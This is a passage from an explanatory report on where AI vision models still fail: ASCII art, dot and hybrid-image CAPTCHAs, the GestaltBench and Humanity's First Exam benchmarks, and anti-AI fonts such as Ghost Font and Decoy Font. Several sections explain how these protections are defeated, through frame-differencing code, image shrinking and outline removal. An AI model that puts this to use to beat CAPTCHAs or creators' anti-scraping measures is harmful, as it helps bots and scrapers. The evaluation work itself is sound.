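| GPT-4o mini | 73.6% | 75.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 77.3% | 73.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6% | 76.4% | 76.5% |

Adding the text to the image never raised a model's score by more than a fraction of a point, and it lowered GPT-5 mini's by four points. Jia and colleagues also found that no model benefited from having both. GPT-5 mini did much worse on text than the older GPT-4o mini, though the test limited replies to 50 tokens, which left little room for a model to reason before answering. The main results include no human score, so it is unclear how much of the remaining quarter comes from drawings that people would also misidentify.

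Luo, Fu and colleagues also had three older GPT models draw ASCII art, and compared the drawings using CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. CLIP could hardly tell whether two drawings showed the same kind of thing, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The researchers blame poor drawings in one part of the paper and CLIP's limits in another. Without human ratings of the drawings, it is impossible to tell which is responsible.

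### An ASCII CAPTCHA

In April 2026, Chong reported a test of whether ASCII lettering could work as a CAPTCHA. A program generated 500 random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits and drew each one in one of more than 50 typed fonts. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three open models received the strings as text, and all but one also received them as images. Gemini 3 Pro appears in only one example, where it ran for more than 145 seconds and got one character right.

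No model read a whole string correctly from text. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.16% on images, and the other models scored zero. That 0.16% was one correct answer in 628 tries, according to *Design rationale*, a page on the test's website. Chong also measured how closely each answer resembled the right string. Gemini 3 Flash again did best, with an average similarity of 55% on images and 39% on text. GPT-5.2 averaged 28% on images and 13% on text.

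The near-zero scores are less striking than they look, because a single wrong character makes the whole answer wrong. If a model read each character correctly 55% of the time, independently of the others, it would get an 11-character string right about once in 700 tries (0.55¹¹). Similarity is only a rough stand-in for accuracy per character, but the calculation shows that a model can read half the letters and still score almost nothing. The same model would score higher on shorter strings.

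Long strings are hard for people too. Someone who reads 98% of characters correctly would read an entire 11-character string correctly only 80% of the time. The strings can contain both the letter O and the digit 0, which look nearly the same in some typed fonts. If every letter and digit is equally likely, nearly half of all 11-character strings contain at least one of the two. Chong did not measure how well people read the strings and acknowledges this limitation. The test therefore shows that the models failed, but the only evidence that people would pass is a few examples that look easy.

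The models answered at their default settings, and Chong mentions no tools. The text version would probably be much easier for a model that could run code. The strings were drawn with a freely available library, so an attacker could use it to draw every letter in every font and then search the puzzle for matches. Under the 2003 definition, a CAPTCHA should still work against an attacker who has that library.

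Chong doesn't expect the gap to last, and writes that there is no defensible reason why ASCII art should be fundamentally hard for vision models. The puzzles might still deter bots if solving them remains expensive. But Gemini 3 Flash, the most successful model, took only two seconds per text puzzle and about three per image, so a bot could make many attempts. The results predate GPT-6, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on newer models.

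### Numbers in dots and words in pieces

Ishihara plates, which opticians use to test colour vision, hide a number in a field of coloured dots. People can see the number only by grouping dots of similar colour. In *HueManity*, Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2025) generated 83,850 such images, each with two hidden characters.

The researchers tested nine models in May 2025 on 1,000 two-digit numbers and 1,000 pairs that mixed letters and digits. GPT-4.1 did best, reading 33.6% of the numbers and 3.0% of the mixed pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read 0.4% of the numbers and none of the mixed pairs. Sixteen people with normal colour vision read 99.4% of the numbers and 93.3% of the mixed pairs, and their few errors were mostly between similar characters, such as lowercase and capital S. The researchers do not mention any tools.

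As a matched control, the test also showed the same characters in plain white on black. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both read every number in this version, and GPT-4.1 read 80% of the mixed pairs. The models could therefore recognise the characters and follow the instructions, so the dots caused nearly all of the failures on numbers. Some replies, though, identified the picture as an Ishihara test without attempting an answer.

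Machines can learn to read the dots. Grover and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network designed in 2015, on 2,000 of the pictures, and it then read 96.5% of the numbers and 94.5% of the mixed pairs. When they trained a small vision-language model, Gemma 3 4B, on 500 pictures, it still scored zero. Its accuracy on the plain white characters also fell from 80% to 0%, and it produced plausible pairs of characters whatever the picture showed.

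The comparison between ResNet-50 and Gemma is too uneven to support Grover and colleagues' view that Gemma's failure is a sign of a deeper limitation in the architecture of such models. ResNet-50 went through its 2,000 pictures 30 times, while Gemma went through its 500 only three times, so ResNet-50 had 40 times as much training. The experiment shows that a little training failed for one small model, but not what more training would do.

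Shrinking the pictures from 900 to 300 pixels on each side helped here as well. On a sample of 100 numbers, GPT-4.1's score rose from 34% to 49% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 18% to 39%. Shrinking blends neighbouring dots into patches, so the outline of the number stands out more. Unlike the poem pictures, these contain no other text, so competing text cannot be the only reason smaller pictures are easier to read.

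Related puzzles are made by cutting up and recombining ordinary writing. For *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 100 four-character Chinese idioms, cut the characters in half and joined parts of different characters into new shapes. They also split 100 eight-letter English words in half and printed one half in red over the other in green, so that the "hard" and "ware" of "hardware", for example, occupy the same space.

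Ten people, each reading their native script, recognised everything. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result on the Chinese idioms, at 5.2%, and GPT-5 had the best on the English words, at 20%. Averaged over models and prompts, the models read "keyboard" 56% of the time but never read "hardware", although people found the two about equally easy.

The English scores may understate what the models could do. The more detailed of the two prompts described the halves as "diagonally fused", although they were printed over each other in two colours. Both prompts also told the models to answer without explanation or thinking. A model with tools could easily solve the problem with a short program that separates red from green, producing two ordinary four-letter pieces. This would not work for cut-up Chinese characters, because the fragments have the same colour and the reader has to know which characters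 they could come from.

### Twelve tasks in November 2026

*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) brought most of these tasks together and tested newer models on them. The name comes from Gestalt psychology, which studies how people perceive separate elements as an organised whole. The test has 2,813 pictures in twelve families, plus 800 ordinary photographs of animals for comparison. Some of the 2,813 are hybrid images, which hide a word or an animal in the layout of a scene, so that the scene dominates up close and the hidden figure appears from a distance. The Turing Eye Test and HC-Bench also use hybrid images.

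Pu and colleagues tested eleven models without tools. For each picture, they gave the model a hint, such as to ignore the individual characters and look at the overall shape, and allowed one reply of at most 1,024 tokens. GLM-5V-Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.AI, had the highest average score of the models, at 29.7%. Seven people averaged 66.4%.

| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | Best of the eleven models | People |
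|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese phrases with missing strokes | 0% | 1.0% | 78.1% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 62.9% |
| Fused Chinese idioms, easier | 0% | 0% | 1.0% (two Gemini models) | 62.9% |
| Fused Chinese idioms, harder | 0% | 0% | 7.7% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 42.9% |
| Animals drawn in characters | 47.4% | 0.9% | 47.4% (GPT-4o) | 68.6% |
| Animals in black and white patches | 83.0% | 72.9% | 88.2% (GLM-5V-Turbo) | 71.4% |
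| Figures in coloured dots | 45.7% | 26.7% | 46.6% (GPT-5.1) | 65.7% |
| Phrases split between text and its shadow | 18.5% | 28.0% | 78.5% (Qwen3.7-Plus) | 77.1% |
| Mirrored text | 50.0% | 49.1% | 78.5% (GLM-5V-Turbo) | 37.1% |
| Abstract portraits of famous people | 0% | 4.0% | 7.9% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 57.1% |
| Words hidden in scenes | 4.6% | 2.0% | 8.4% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 82.9% |
| Phrases hidden in scenes | 7.9% | 0.9% | 17.5% (two open models) | 88.6% |
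| Animals hidden in scenes | 1.6% | 1.4% | 5.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 80.0% |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On four of the twelve, the best model did better than people. No single model was good at everything, but using the best model for each task would raise the average from 29.7% to 38.7%. The largest gaps were in finding hidden words, phrases and animals, where people scored at least 80% and no model scored above 18%. The models usually described the surrounding scene accurately, so they had evidently received the picture and missed only the hidden figure.

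Some rows also test more than whether a model can see the shape. GPT-4o's 50% on mirrored text came from reading all 107 English sentences and none of the 107 Chinese phrases. On the portraits, a model can see the face clearly and still fail because it doesn't know the person or declines to name them.

The human scores are also less certain than the table suggests. Each person answered five questions per task, so each figure in the last column rests on 35 answers. Of the 120 pictures that people saw, a majority solved only 80, and nobody solved 13. About a third of the sample therefore doesn't show a perceptual gap, however badly the models did on it. Human scores also depend heavily on the pictures and the readers. People scored 100% on the cut-up Chinese characters in *Visible Yet Unreadable* but only 63% and 43% on the artistic fused idioms here.

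The most surprising result is that several newer models did far worse than older ones at recognising animals drawn in characters. GPT-4o, from 2024, recognised 47.4% of 321 drawings, and GPT-5.1 recognised 44.6%, but GPT-5.5 recognised only three drawings. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5V-Turbo recognised none, while LLaVA-Next-110B, an open model from 2024, recognised 36.5%. GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 both scored about 80% on ordinary photographs of animals, so GPT-5.5 had not become worse at recognising animals in general.

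Pu and colleagues did not establish the cause. The limit of 1,024 tokens could hurt a model that reasons at length before it answers. But GPT-5.5 recognised 73% of the animals in black and white patches under the same limit, so the limit can explain the collapse only if pictures made of characters led to much longer reasoning. Better OCR is another possible cause, given the trade-off that Jia and colleagues found in open models, but it doesn't fit every error. For example, GLM-5V-Turbo correctly described one picture as ASCII art and noted how densely the characters were packed, but mistook a cow for a person with long hair.

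Image size might also matter. The drawings were 1,200 pixels wide, and models differ in how much they shrink a picture before reading it. If GPT-5.5 received more of the fine detail than GPT-4o did, that may have put it at a disadvantage, since smaller pictures helped in Wang and Grover's tests. Showing GPT-5.5 the same animals at a third of the size would have checked this, but Pu and colleagues did not report doing so.

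These results are recent, but they do not cover the best models of late 2026, because Pu and colleagues tested no Claude model and no model of the GPT-6 generation. Performance dropped from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, so newer models may not do better on a given task, but a later model could regain the ability just as abruptly.

### From a gap to a usable test

Pu and colleagues also built a prototype CAPTCHA from four of their tasks, with four puzzles for each task. Each puzzle is a grid of nine pictures, and the visitor has to select every picture that contains, say, a zebra. Seven people and three models (GLM-5V-Turbo, Qwen3.7-Plus and GPT-5.5) attempted all 16 puzzles. An answer counted as correct only if it included all the right pictures and no others.

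| Kind of picture | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in black and white patches | 57.1% | 83.3% |
| Animals drawn in characters | 78.6% | 0% |
| Words hidden in scenes | 96.4% | 0% |
| Animals hidden in scenes | 32.1% | 0% |
| All 16 puzzles | 66.1% | 20.8% |

A difference of 45 percentage points between people's and bots' pass rates is large for an experiment, but too small for this prototype to work well on a website. A site that allowed one try would turn away a third of its human visitors and admit a fifth of the bots. Neither allowing three tries nor requiring two passes in a row would make the prototype good enough. If tries were independent, the first rule would admit 96% of people but also 50% of bots, and the second would admit only 4% of bots but turn away 56% of people.

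Results on successive puzzles are also probably not independent. The models passed only on the black and white patches, where two of the three solved every puzzle. A bot that could request new puzzles without penalty could keep doing so until it got one of that kind. People's results probably also depend on the kind of picture, because someone who cannot find hidden animals in one grid is likely to fail at the next.

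The obvious fix is to keep only the two kinds of puzzle that worked best, animals drawn in characters and words hidden in scenes. On those eight puzzles, people passed 87.5% of the time and the models failed all 24 attempts. But 24 attempts are too few to show that the puzzles would keep bots out. A bot with a true pass rate of nearly 12% would fail all 24 attempts about one time in 20, and if allowed three tries, it would get in almost a third of the time.

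The three models were also the wrong ones for testing pictures made of characters. In the main benchmark, they had recognised 0%, 0% and 0.9% of animals drawn this way, while GPT-4o recognised 47%. If GPT-4o found each zebra at that rate and selected nothing else, it would solve about one in ten grids containing three zebras. It might do better, because looking for a named animal is easier than naming an unknown one. An attacker would choose the model that suits the puzzle and would also try shrinking the pictures, which takes almost no effort. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype still needs testing against attackers who adapt to it and would need an alternative for people with impaired vision.

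## Do fonts designed to defeat AI work?

A typeface meant to hide writing from AI has to work for longer than a CAPTCHA, which only has to keep a program out while the visitor is answering it. Anyone can save a picture of the text and try again with next year's model. Designers still make such typefaces. Some want to protect private messages or stop AI companies from collecting published work, and some teachers want to stop students from copying assignments into a chatbot. As recently as July 2026, two of these designs misled leading models that were given a picture or video and a plain question. But the same month, users reported getting the hidden text by telling a model what to look for or letting it write code.

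### Disguised letters

The graphic designer Sang Mun released ZXX, the best-known early example of such a font, as a free download in May 2012. Mun had worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA) for two years while serving in the Korean military, and wanted to make text unreadable to scanning software, whether used by a government agency or a lone hacker. Mun explains in the essay *Making Democracy Legible* that the name is a Library of Congress code for material with no linguistic content. The essay also discusses Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about NSA surveillance, and later accounts often date the typeface to that year.

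ZXX has six styles: Sans, Bold, Camo, False, Noise and Xed. Mun wanted OCR software to misread the typeface in some cases and read nothing in others. The sample images label Bold as readable by OCR and a mixture of styles as unreadable, so a writer had to use the disguised styles to get any protection.

*ZXX and Cryptographic Typefaces* (Betancourt, 2013) pointed out that ZXX defeated only the OCR software that existed when Mun made it, because its letterforms are fixed. Anyone who downloads the font can print millions of words in it and train a program on them. According to Critical Playground, Eric Lu, who designed the two newest fonts described below, believes current AI models can easily read ZXX and similar typefaces.

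### Stripes, gaps and faded letters

To protect an assignment, teachers only need to make copying it more trouble than it's worth, even if the protection doesn't last for years. In October 2026, Salaun, Ayon and colleagues described in *AIRRI* a system that turns an assignment into a picture that is harder for OCR to read. It widens the gaps between letters and words, fades each letter by a random amount, and lays stripes over the page. It can also scatter small circles over the text, but the main test used none.

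Each letter gets an opacity of 1 − *ur*, where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1 and *r* sets the strength of the fading. The main test used *r* = 0.6, so letters ranged from solid to 40% opacity.

Salaun and colleagues measured two kinds of error. The character error rate is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the OCR output into the original text, divided by the length of the original. If a program reads "river" as "rivet", the rate is 20%. The word error rate is calculated the same way but with whole words, so this mistake gives 100% for that word. The researchers used nine university assignments, averaging 485 words, and a set of school reading passages.

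| System | Text | Character errors, plain | Character errors, protected | Word errors, plain | Word errors, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Assignments | 2.3% | 100% | 10.7% | 100% |
| EasyOCR | Assignments | 6.9% | 55.9% | 24.9% | 96.7% |
| GOT-OCR2 | Assignments | 30.7% | 48.1% | 63.3% | 61.9% |
| Tesseract | Passages | 1.0% | 38.8% | 2.6% | 99.9% |
| EasyOCR | Passages | 7.3% | 81.1% | 24.8% | 97.0% |
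| GOT-OCR2 | Passages | 0.8% | 90.4% | 6.9% | 91.5% |

Tesseract and EasyOCR are widely used OCR programs, and GOT-OCR2 is a newer model built on the same kind of network as language models. GOT-OCR2 got nearly two thirds of the words wrong on the plain assignments, so its result for the protected assignments is hard to interpret. It read the plain passages well, and protecting them clearly worked.

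Tesseract got most of the characters in the passages right but almost every word wrong. The wide gaps between letters may explain part of this, because the character error rate ignores spaces while the word error rate depends on them. If Tesseract reads "river" as "r i v e r", all five characters count as correct but the word counts as wrong. A language model would have little trouble with text like that.

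The researchers therefore also gave the OCR output to ChatGPT, in its fast Instant mode, in July 2026 and asked it to complete the assignments. They scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. ChatGPT lost 7.4% of the points with the plain pages and 55.6% with the protected ones. Most of that loss came from Tesseract, whose output was useless. With EasyOCR's output, in which nearly every word contained an error, ChatGPT still earned 78% of the points. Essay instructions are repetitive, and a model can often guess the task from a few recognizable words. A student needs only one OCR program that works well enough, so the average over all three makes the protection look stronger than it is.

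Students also don't need OCR, since they can paste a screenshot directly into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Salaun and colleagues did not test this, although it is the most likely way for a student to copy the assignment. They gave ChatGPT only the extracted text and did not show a protected page to any leading vision-language model. They acknowledge that they need to try more vision-language models.

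The researchers did not test how well people read the protected pages either. Instead, they interviewed four experts in typography, design and cognitive psychology. All four found vertical stripes readable and diagonal stripes unreadable, especially for skimming. They accepted a fading strength of 50%, which one of them compared to a printer running out of ink. But the appendix lists a stripe angle of 25 degrees for the main test, so the high error rates in the table come from the kind of stripe that all four experts rejected. When the researchers tried each effect separately, stripes raised the character error rate by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 6 for fading and 4 for circles.

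The researchers accept that a determined student can always type the assignment out. Typing an average assignment at 40 words a minute takes about 12 minutes, which is still much less work than writing the essay.

### Showing the picture to a chatbot

For *Legibility vs. Extractability*, Nguyen, Tran and Huynh of Auckland University of Technology made three typefaces, each more distorted than the last, and gave screenshots directly to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini. They give no test dates or model versions, but their latest references are from 2025, so the models are probably old by now.

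DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini read the two milder typefaces almost perfectly, while ChatGPT read 15% to 20% of the characters. On the most distorted typeface, Gemini read about 90% and the others about 5%. People also found that typeface difficult and rated its readability 2 out of 5. All four models read about 90% when the colours shifted. Three also read about 90% when lines moved across the text. For ChatGPT, the study reports about 0% in its table but about 90% in its text.

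Only one method stopped all four models. It blurs the whole page except for a small area around the mouse pointer. At a distance *d* from the pointer, the blur is β(1 − exp(−*d*²/2σ²)), where β is the maximum blur and σ sets the size of the clear area. The blur reaches 39% of the maximum at a distance of σ and 86% at 2σ. The models read about 5% of the text, while people rated the page 4 out of 5.

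This comparison isn't fair, because the people could move the mouse and the models had only a screenshot. A person with the same screenshot would also fail, since most of its text is too blurred to read. Nguyen and colleagues "strongly believe" that the method will remain effective as OCR improves. But a student could record the screen while sweeping the pointer across the page, and an agent that controls a browser could move the pointer itself.

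### Words that exist only in motion

Text made of moving dots also depends on information that a screenshot leaves out. Each frame is a grid of random black and white squares, and the letters differ from the background only in how the squares move. In this small example, # is a black square and . is a white one:

```
Frame 1      Frame 2      Difference
# . . . #    . # # . #    . . . . .
. # # # .    # . # . #    . . X . .
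. . # # .    . # . # .    . . X . .
# . . . .    . . . # .    . . X . .
# # . # #    # . # . .    . . X . .
. # # . #    # # . # #    . . . . .
```

The hidden letter is an I that fills the middle column. Between the two frames, the squares in that column move up one row and all the others move down one row. Squares that move off the top or bottom reappear at the opposite edge. Neither frame alone contains the letter, because squares inside the letter are as likely to be black as squares outside it.

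To find the letter, a program slides frame 1 down by one row and compares it with frame 2. The background now matches everywhere. The X marks in the third panel show the squares that still differ, all in the middle column. The top and bottom squares of the letter are missing because they happen to match. Comparing another pair of frames would probably fill them in.

People do something similar without trying, because the visual system groups things that move together. Upadhyay and colleagues used this kind of opposing motion for the words and objects in SpookyBench, the videos described earlier that no model could read without tools. The six viewers rated the words 4.8 out of 5 for clarity. Some models gave the same answer whatever the video contained. Qwen models, for example, kept answering "clock" or "coffee cup".

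The researchers trained two open models, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on 400 of the videos for up to 30 rounds, but both still scored zero. This is weak evidence of a deep limitation because 400 videos is a small training set, but a second experiment provides stronger evidence. Two recent vision networks, V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3, had only to decide whether a clip contained a hidden figure. They did no better than chance and could not even memorise their training clips. Yet the researchers used a standard motion-estimation program to draw the outlines that let GPT-4o read many of the videos. The networks lacked an operation that ordinary software can perform, so a model that can run such software has a way around the problem.

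### Ghost Font

Lu, the founder of the AI typography company Mixfont, released Ghost Font in July 2026, a web page that turns a message of up to 36 characters into a short video of moving dots. Lu was worried about bots collecting people's work without permission, according to Creative Bloq's *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI* (2026). The post announcing Ghost Font received almost 18 million views in three days.

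Each video also contains a faint, still decoy that reads "written in ghost font". If a program averages many frames, the moving dots blend into grey and the decoy stands out. Averaging and blurring are obvious ways to process a noisy video, so an agent looking for a hidden message is likely to find the decoy first and accept it as the answer.

Lu tested Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and both returned the decoy. Mixfont's *Ghost Font* reports that both models could write code but still struggled until Lu told them exactly which technique to look for. Creative Bloq's reporter tried ChatGPT and Gemini, which also found only the decoy.

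Users of the technology forum Hacker News reported better results the same month. One gave GPT-5.6 a video of a message they had typed themselves and asked only what it said. The model measured how each part of the picture moved, turned the measurements into a black-and-white map of the letters, and read it. Another user reported that Claude Fable also read a video when asked a plain question. A third gave GPT-5.6 Sol a one-second recording. After three minutes the model recognised that the text was defined by motion, and after four it had a picture of the letters. It kept looking for more before answering after 13 minutes and 36 seconds.

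Nobody has checked these reports, and some of the claimed successes are doubtful. Ghost Font's sample message is "Ghost Font", nearly the same as the decoy, so a user could easily mistake one for the other. The user with the 13-minute run also gave the model a still photograph, and after nine and a half minutes it answered "written in ghost font". This answer was the decoy, since a still frame doesn't contain the real message. The most convincing report is from the user who typed their own text, because the model could not have got that text from the decoy.

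Another Hacker News user told Claude Fable to use OpenCV, a free image-processing library, and the program it wrote works much like the grid example. The program measures how far the background has moved between two frames, shifts one frame back by that amount and subtracts it from the other. It does this for five pairs of frames, averages the results, blurs the image lightly and turns each pixel black or white. It uses only five pairs because the letters drift slowly and a longer average would smear them.

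In Fast Company Middle East's *This anti-AI font was made with AI*, Lu argues that slowing AI down is useful even if Ghost Font doesn't stop it completely. That argument is reasonable for a message that only a few people will ever try to read. It is much weaker against a company that collects text from millions of pages. If Ghost Font became popular, someone would need to write a decoding program only once, and decoding each new video would then take very little effort. Lu does not present Ghost Font as a security tool, and Tom's Guide's *Someone created a 'Ghost Font' that humans can read but AI can't* warns readers not to hide passwords in it.

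### Two words in the same place

A few days after Ghost Font, Lu released Decoy Font, which needs no motion. It puts two letters in the same place, one as a thin, sharp outline and the other as a soft grey mass behind it. People can read either letter, depending on how they look. The models in Lu's demonstrations read only the outline.

The result is a hybrid image, which combines the coarse shapes of one picture with the fine detail of another. If A is the word meant for people and B is the decoy, the recipe is:

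hybrid = blur(A) + (B − blur(B))

Blurring A leaves only its large shapes, and subtracting a blurred copy of B from B leaves only its edges. A familiar example combines two faces so that viewers see Albert Einstein up close and Marilyn Monroe from a distance.

Squinting blurs the whole picture. This hardly changes blur(A), which is already blurred, but it removes most of the fine detail that makes up B, leaving word A. Moving away from the screen has the same effect, because the eye cannot make out thin lines at a distance.

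Shrinking the picture works for a similar reason. Suppose the grey strokes of A are 40 pixels wide and the outlines of B are 2 pixels wide. Shrinking the picture to a tenth of its width replaces each block of 10 by 10 pixels with one pixel of their average shade. The grey strokes become four pixels wide and stay nearly as dark. An outline that runs straight through a block covers 20 of its 100 pixels, so it keeps a fifth of its contrast and fades into the background.

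Models shrink pictures above a size limit before reading them, which might let them see the hidden word. But the sample image on Mixfont's *Decoy Font* page is 1,200 by 630 pixels and uses only about a fifth of the patches that recent Claude models accept, so they would receive it at full size, with its outlines intact.

Lu showed GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 a picture in which people see "sleep early" behind the outlined words "binge shows". Both models answered "binge shows", according to Dezeen's *Decoy Font protects messages from being read by AI*. A writer can choose both the hidden and the outlined words on Mixfont's website, but the downloadable font file adds meaningless letters as the decoy. These letters led some chatbots to treat the picture as suspicious and offer help analysing it.

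AI models often found the hidden text in Decoy Font when users gave them a hint. One Hacker News user showed GPT, Claude and Gemini a sample picture, and all three read out the outlined words. When the user told them the picture also contained hidden text, GPT-5.6 found it, Gemini found part of it and Claude found none. Some of these successes may come from recognising a famous picture, since one reply from GPT-5.6 Sol named Decoy Font and explained how it worked. Another user avoided this problem by making a new picture. GPT read the decoy at first but found the hidden word when the user asked it to look for one.

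The picture's size also mattered. A user reported that a small Gemma model read the outlines until the picture was reduced to 150 by 150 pixels, with no other changes, and then read the hidden words instead. As with the poem lettering and the coloured dots described earlier, the model could recognise the large shapes once the fine detail was gone. Another user posted a single command for a free image editor that removes the thin outlines and leaves the grey letters.

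Lu told Dezeen that AI might read Decoy Font easily within "just a few months". *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), a September study named after one of Lu's examples, found that vision-language models read only one of two overlaid layers of text, while people could read both. Pu and colleagues reported similar results in November for words hidden in scenes. But neither study tested Claude models or the GPT-6 generation, and nobody appears to have published a systematic test of Ghost Font or Decoy Font on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Lu's forecast therefore remains unchecked for the best models, though a model that shrank every picture and read it a second time could probably read Decoy Font easily.

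Decoy Font also protects only pictures of text. If someone uses the font file on an ordinary web page, the page still contains the plain message, and a scraper can copy it without looking at the letters. Other fonts address this by having the page store different characters from the ones it displays. *This free anti-AI font was designed to fool the bots* (Foley, 2026) describes one of them, Sans AI, as looking like Courier but turning into nonsense when a program copies the text.

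### Costs to human readers

People scored almost perfectly on SpookyBench, but many users on Hacker News struggled with Ghost Font. Some could see only the decoy. One of them suspected that a phone screen had shrunk the dots until they blurred together, much as they do when a model resizes an image. Another user got a headache, and a colour-blind user found the text very difficult to read, although the dots are black and white. Popular Science also found it hard on the eyes.

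Small text is especially hard to read with this method because each letter must contain enough dots for their shared movement to be visible. A user who had built a similar page reported that text the size of an ordinary forum post was almost unreadable. Slow playback also affects words more than pictures. At ten frames per second, people in Upadhyay and colleagues' study recognised 80% of the hidden objects but only 35.8% of the words. Someone whose old phone plays video badly could therefore be unable to read a message meant for them.

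Decoy Font is more comfortable to read, but what a person sees depends on their eyesight and their screen. One user saw "sorry robot" with reading glasses on and "happy human" with them off. Another could read only the decoy on a large monitor until they zoomed out. People with low vision often enlarge text to read it, but enlarging Decoy Font makes the outlines clearer, so they may read the message meant for machines.

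Screen readers, which read text aloud to blind people, need text that software can process. One Hacker News user tried two of them on Ghost Font, and neither worked. Doty had already objected in 2015, on a mailing list of the W3C, the organisation that sets web standards, that people with limited vision who used a screen reader could not read text scrambled by an earlier font. A blind person who asked an AI model to read a Decoy Font picture aloud would be even worse off, because the model might confidently read out the decoy.

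A website can fix this by attaching a plain-text description to the picture, as accessibility guidelines recommend. But AI systems can read that description as easily as a screen reader can, so they don't need to read the font.

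## Which ordinary sights and sounds do the best models still miss?

Unlike CAPTCHAs and anti-AI fonts, ordinary sights and sounds aren't designed to confuse machines, but in 2026 leading models still got some of them wrong. They miscounted objects such as coffee mugs on a table, misjudged which way an animal was looking, lost their place when following a rope through a tangle, and misunderstood a speaker when other people were talking.

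How often the best models fail depends heavily on the test. In November 2026, one model correctly answered 97.8% of a set of elementary questions. On another set from that month that people find easy, no model scored above 65.6%, even with three tries at each question.

### Elementary questions

The higher score comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, which began with embarrassing mistakes that people had shared on social media after new models came out. Kelly and colleagues used these mistakes, along with other lists of failures and school-level exams, to draw up 500 trial questions, which they sorted into 23 basic skills, such as counting objects. They then wrote new questions for each skill. In one, the model has to count the foreground mugs that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

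The rule that some current model had to fail each question was easy to meet, since any of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, only had to make one mistake in four tries. A question also had to be easy to explain, need no special knowledge, and make a wrong answer look absurd. The team wrote four variants of each question and again kept only those that some model had failed, which gave 315 families. The human test described earlier removed 64 of them. An audit for ambiguity and wrong reference answers removed another 115, nearly half of the rest, which suggests that tests without such an audit contain many bad questions. Dropping one variant from each remaining family left 544 questions, 316 of them with a picture.

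These are some of the November 2026 results, without tools and at each model's highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Single-try accuracy | Consistency score | Consistency, vision questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
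| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |

On single tries, 12 of the 18 models scored higher than people, who scored 90.8%. People answered only the original question in each family, but the models scored about the same on originals and variants, so the comparison is reasonable. The choice of questions, as explained earlier, also favoured people. For the best models, most of these questions no longer show a perceptual gap.

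Most of the pictures came from Google's image generator, and a Gemini model graded the answers. OpenAI's models still scored highest on the questions with pictures, so this gave Gemini no visible advantage.

### A few pictures cause most of the errors

The consistency score requires sixteen right answers in a row. If GPT-6.2 Astra had the same 97.8% chance of answering any question correctly, it would score about 70% (0.978¹⁶). It scored 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated on a few questions.

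The model gave 73 wrong answers in 3,264 tries. It got a question right at least once in four tries 97.9% of the time, hardly more often than on a single try, so extra tries barely helped. These numbers are consistent with the model getting only about 11 questions wrong on all six tries, which would account for 66 of the 73 errors.

Models usually fail on one picture rather than a whole skill. In most question families where the top 12 models made any errors, they missed only one of the four questions. Models from different companies also tended to miss the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Together, the 18 models got it wrong on 78 of 108 tries, but made only 11 mistakes on the other three questions combined. A user who doubts an answer therefore can't rely on asking again or asking another company's model.

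Some of these shared failures may not be perceptual gaps. The team had people solve the original questions but not the variants, which it checked for ambiguity. A variant that nearly every model fails could therefore be harder for people too.

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause. It attributed 31% to misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture and 23% to miscounting. Together with other visual errors, these made up 73%. More than half of the counting errors were near misses, such as being off by one. Partly hidden objects, like keys bunched on a ring, contributed to 16% of the failures. Gemini 4 Carbon sorted the same failures independently and chose the same cause 84% of the time, so the overall breakdown probably doesn't depend on which model did the sorting.

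Longer reasoning helped little with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Across the 18 models, scores rose by an average of 1.9 percentage points for counting objects, compared with 29.7 for logical deduction. GPT-6.2 Sol did slightly worse on vision with more reasoning, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

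People and models also find different skills hard. On the 315 candidate questions, people did best on vision, at 84%, and worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks, at 76%. On the final questions, the models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks. The order is reversed, though the percentages can't be compared directly because the two sets of questions differ. Across 19 skills, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

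Some of the human errors were careless. Three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. But the models did no better on questions that all four people solved than on questions that one person missed.

Vision scores are rising quickly. The consistency score on vision questions rose from 30.5% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% with its successor, Fable 5.2. With only 51 families of vision questions, the margins of error are wide (roughly 19% to 43% for the older model and 49% to 75% for the newer one), but the improvement is still clear. OpenAI's score rose from 73.9% with GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

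All four models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the selection did not favour the newer ones. Comparisons with GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 would exaggerate the progress, since those models' failures helped determine which questions entered the test.

### Puzzles that need repeated looking

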